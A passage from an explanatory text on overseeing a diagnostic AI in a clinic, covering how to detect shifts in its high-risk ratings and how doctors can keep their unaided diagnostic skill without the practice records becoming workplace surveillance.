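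The clinic can also watch for changes in the cases its machine receives, without waiting for diagnoses. Suppose the machine normally rates 2% of patients as high risk. In a month with 1,000 patients, the clinic should expect about 20 such ratings. The probability of getting 40 or more by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. If that happens, sicker patients may be arriving, or a change in equipment may be affecting the machine's ratings. In either case, the machine's clean record comes from a different mix of cases, and the clinic should check a fresh sample before relying on that record.

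Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI to preserve their skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) also considers restoring lost practice the most direct remedy in principle. But if the machine is better than a doctor, practising without it on real patients could harm them. She can practise on old cases with known diagnoses, and the clinic can track her unaided score over time. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that records of how people review AI can turn into workplace surveillance. A doctor who expects a manager to use her practice scores against her has a reason to avoid difficult cases, which are the ones she most needs to practise.
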